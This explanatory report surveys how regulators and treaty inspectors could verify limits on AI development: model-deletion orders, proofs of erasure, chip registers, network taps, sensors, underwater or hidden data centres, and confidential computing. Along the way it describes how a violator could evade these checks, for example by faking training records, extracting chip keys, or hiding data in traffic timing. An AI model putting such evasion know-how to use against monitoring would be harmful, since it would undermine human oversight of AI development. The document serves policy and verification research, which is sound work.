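American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company Everalbum of misleading users of its photo app about facial recognition and of using their pictures to develop it. Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with those pictures and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The order did not remove the company's ability to build other models. The company, by then renamed Paravision, said it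 had already released a new one that used none of the pictures.

In the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, the company is paying far more but keeping its models. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training AI on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that another judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections.

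Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives a payment of about $3,127 for each of 440,490 works, after legal costs. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and several parties filed appeals in August 2026. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the authors, says in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and all copies, and certified that it had not used them in any commercial model. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* adds that Anthropic must destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment and confirm the destruction in writing.

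| Case | Payment | What the company must destroy | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | None | Some users' photos and face data, and models built with users' photos | Its know-how and later models |
| WW International (Weight Watchers), 2022 | $1.5 million | Data collected from children without parental consent, and algorithms built on it | Its other data and products |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Pirated books and copies of them | Its models, and books it bought and scanned |

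Anthropic's payment per work is about four times the legal minimum for copyright damages. The total of $1.5 billion is less than 1 percent of the company's $183 billion valuation in September 2025 (*Judge endorses Anthropic's $1.5 bn copyright settlement*). Nobody has established how much of that value came from pirated books, so although the settlement compensates authors, it is unclear whether Anthropic still profited from the piracy.

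In all three cases, outsiders depend mainly on the company's written statements. A company that lies to an American court or regulator risks prosecution, which gives its statements some weight. Governments that settle with each other have no such court and need physical evidence.

### Proofs of erasure

A proof of erasure lets an inspector check that a device has overwritten its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a simple version for small devices in 2010. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the whole memory, and only then reveals a key that the device must use to calculate a short code from all the data. Because random data cannot be compressed, a device that returns the correct code must have stored all of it and overwritten whatever was there before.

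The inspector has to know how much memory the device has and keep the device from getting help from another machine. A cluster of 50,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each has 4,000 terabytes of memory. If the random data filled 99 percent of that, the remaining 40 terabytes could still hold 20 copies of a 2-terabyte model, and the cluster's disks would hold many more. Even a perfect result would not rule out a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a drive in someone's desk.

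Proofs of erasure are therefore more useful for clearing a data centre before monitoring starts, or before chips change hands, than for proving that a model no longer exists. To stop a violator from using a hidden copy, inspectors must monitor the chips that could run it. Monitoring works better against mass use than small-scale use, because 25 of these chips have enough memory to hold the whole model.

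### Declared and undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check what declared chips are doing and rule out large numbers of undeclared ones. For declared chips, they need to know that the owner described each job truthfully, that the job was allowed, and that the chips did nothing else. Undeclared chips might be in a locked room of a known data centre or at an unreported site, which is the same completeness problem that inspectors faced in Iraq.

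A violator will choose whichever route inspectors are less likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of attempts to misuse declared chips but only 40 percent of hidden data centres, a violator who knows this will build a hidden data centre and have a 60 percent chance of escaping detection.

Suppose a settlement bans any training run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If the country has 5 million such chips, the violator needs only 1 percent of them.

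Suppose the violator kept research from an earlier violation that makes training four times as efficient. The same 50,000 chips could then produce an equally capable model in about 14 days, or 12,500 chips, only 0.25 percent of the inventory, could do it in 58 days.

Because of this retained knowledge, the settlement therefore needs stricter accounting of chip use. Five million chips supply 1,825 million chip-days a year. If inspectors cannot explain 1 percent of that, about 18 million chip-days are missing, enough for six of the original runs or 25 of the more efficient ones.

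The more efficient run also needs only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so it would not break the ban. The parties would have to set a lower limit for a violator known to have better methods, or define the ban by what a model can do. Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to last indefinitely, because chips become more numerous and training methods improve. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

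### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared chips.

| Layer | What it could detect | How it could fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model that a chip used | The chip's maker or owner finds a way around them | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure against a state |
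| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Encryption hides the traffic, or some links have no tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | More computing than the owner declared | The violation is smaller than the margin of error | Needs new equipment and solutions to technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | The team is small, loyal or frightened | Could start with little preparation |
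| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Staff lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and orders | The violator guards its secrets well, or others distrust the evidence | States already use it |

Chips can help verify their own use through secure boot, a feature that lets them run only approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a certificate naming the code, data and model. No other layer of verification gives such a direct view of the computation. But Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and that 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD technologies were revealed in 2024. Owners usually cannot repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

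Chips could also be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Withholding licences would disable hidden chips as well as declared ones, provided the violator could not tamper with them. But whoever issues the licences would have power over another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Sensors separate from the AI chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine a simple sensor more easily than a chip. Network taps would sample the data passing between chips. Other sensors would measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors would compare the results with what they would expect from the declared jobs. Inspectors would also repeat random stretches of a declared training run on computers they trust, to see whether they get the same model. A developer might fake its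 training records to pass this test, and researchers have not fully solved that problem. Precise accounting might take a sensor for every chip. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more computing unaccounted for.

The other three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence and having them meet inspectors regularly, so that an employer cannot easily silence them. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

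If six independent verification layers each had an even chance of detecting a violation, a violator would escape all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat three of the layers at once: whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of escape would rise to about 6 percent. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as only "largely independent", and nobody has measured how well any of them would work against a state.

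### Recording data-centre traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to inspectors. A device on each outside connection calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the company stores the data.

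Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The company must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it was allowed. If the company sends altered data, its hash will not match. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. If better methods let the company hide its work in a quarter as many records, inspectors need 12,800 checks for the same chance.

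The company might still hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in technical fields that nobody normally reads. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random values that both sides help generate. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals it needs to check, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

This would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but it would not stop the computation itself. Even a slow leak could matter if the result is an idea. At 1 kilobyte a second, sending out a 2-terabyte model would take more than 60 years, but sending out a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take ten seconds.

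Inspectors would also have to make sure that no data left by another route, such as an unmonitored cable or a drive in someone's pocket. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not tested a device. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

### Tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous building. Chip production is also easier to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the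 most advanced chip-printing machines. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, hidden chips can come only from the stock that existed when the settlement began.

Inspectors can check a chip register by sampling it. If 1 percent of the registered chips have left their declared sites, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 0.25 percent have left, inspectors need a sample of 1,200 for the same chance. They must then find out whether each missing chip was diverted or broke and was thrown away.

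*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. One is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator could get around this check by extracting the chip's secret key and using it to answer from another device.

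Another method is to ask an owner to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Inspectors can also visit, but they need to do more than read serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work.

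### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organization that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner, and the banned run in the earlier example would need only 50,000.

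Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. To stay below that size, a violator would have to spread the original run over at least six sites, or only two with the more efficient method. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification.

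A violator might put its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an underwater cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. A submarine cable could supply enough power and cold water would cool the chips well, but engineers could not easily reach them for repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the underwater cluster would be interrupted about every half hour.

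An underwater computing cluster would be hard to detect by its heat once it was running. Its construction would be easier to detect, because the builders would need large pressure vessels and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

### Verifying limits on research

A settlement might also limit research, since better methods let a violator do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits or help secure it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

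Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight chips are fewer than two per million in an inventory of 5 million. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether a promising idea works at scale, and these are easier to detect. The number of people who can advance the most capable systems is also limited, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. An agreement could place permanent inspectors in the main laboratories, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978, and require researchers to register their plans. If both sides trusted them, AI systems could search a company's code for banned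 work and report nothing else.

Scher recommends uncovering secret projects by rewarding whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher expects that criminalizing the research would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. It is least convincing for a state that has already cheated, because such a state has a trained team and can promise not to prosecute its own researchers.

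### How soon could inspectors start?

Researchers disagree about how ready these methods are. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart list still need years of development, but they think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if governments allowed enough physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared chips. They consider inspectors, cameras and existing measurement proposals technically sufficient, because inspectors could cut the power if they were still in doubt.

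*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counters that record how much computing a chip has done, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

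These judgements differ partly because the authors consider different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing chips' responses as highly effective, but they consider smugglers and companies that evade export controls. Baker and colleagues assume a state might control the designer, the factory and the data centre. Ansari also reports that software has recognized AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

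Access for inspectors and better instruments can partly substitute for each other. Inspectors need far simpler equipment to confirm that a chip is switched off than to confirm that it is doing only permitted work. An early settlement could therefore require the violator to shut down an agreed share of its chips while engineers develop better instruments. The violator would lose all legitimate use of those chips, and the shutdown would not reveal hidden ones.

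### Checking compliance without learning secrets

Inspectors who could read a company's models and code could also steal them, and wider access might make a state less secure. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computing cluster. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the doors, cables and radio signals so that its secrets cannot leak. The company's model and records go in, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

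A pass-or-fail answer contains one bit of information, so the results of a million tests would release at most 125 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a 2-terabyte model. This limit protects research findings less well than it protects the model, because a single answer could reveal whether a rival uses a particular method. Both sides would need to agree on what inspectors may ask.

Fixed tests give inspectors the least information, but a violator can prepare for them. Human inspectors can follow up suspicious results, but they will remember what they learn. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will have the same problem. AI inspectors could investigate more flexibly than fixed tests allow and have their memory erased afterwards, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when they will be capable and reliable enough.

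Confidential Computing, a set of security features in some chips, is another way to test a model without exposing it. The chip lets an agreed program use encrypted data from both sides and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The participants in that pilot were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break current versions of the technology.

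Researchers have not yet demonstrated a way to record everything a large cluster does, or to reliably expose training records designed to deceive inspectors. Reproducing a model's answers exactly is also difficult because small differences in how chips calculate can change the output. A violator could hide information in those differences. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilot systems and having intelligence agencies or other experts try to defeat them before anyone mass-produces the equipment.
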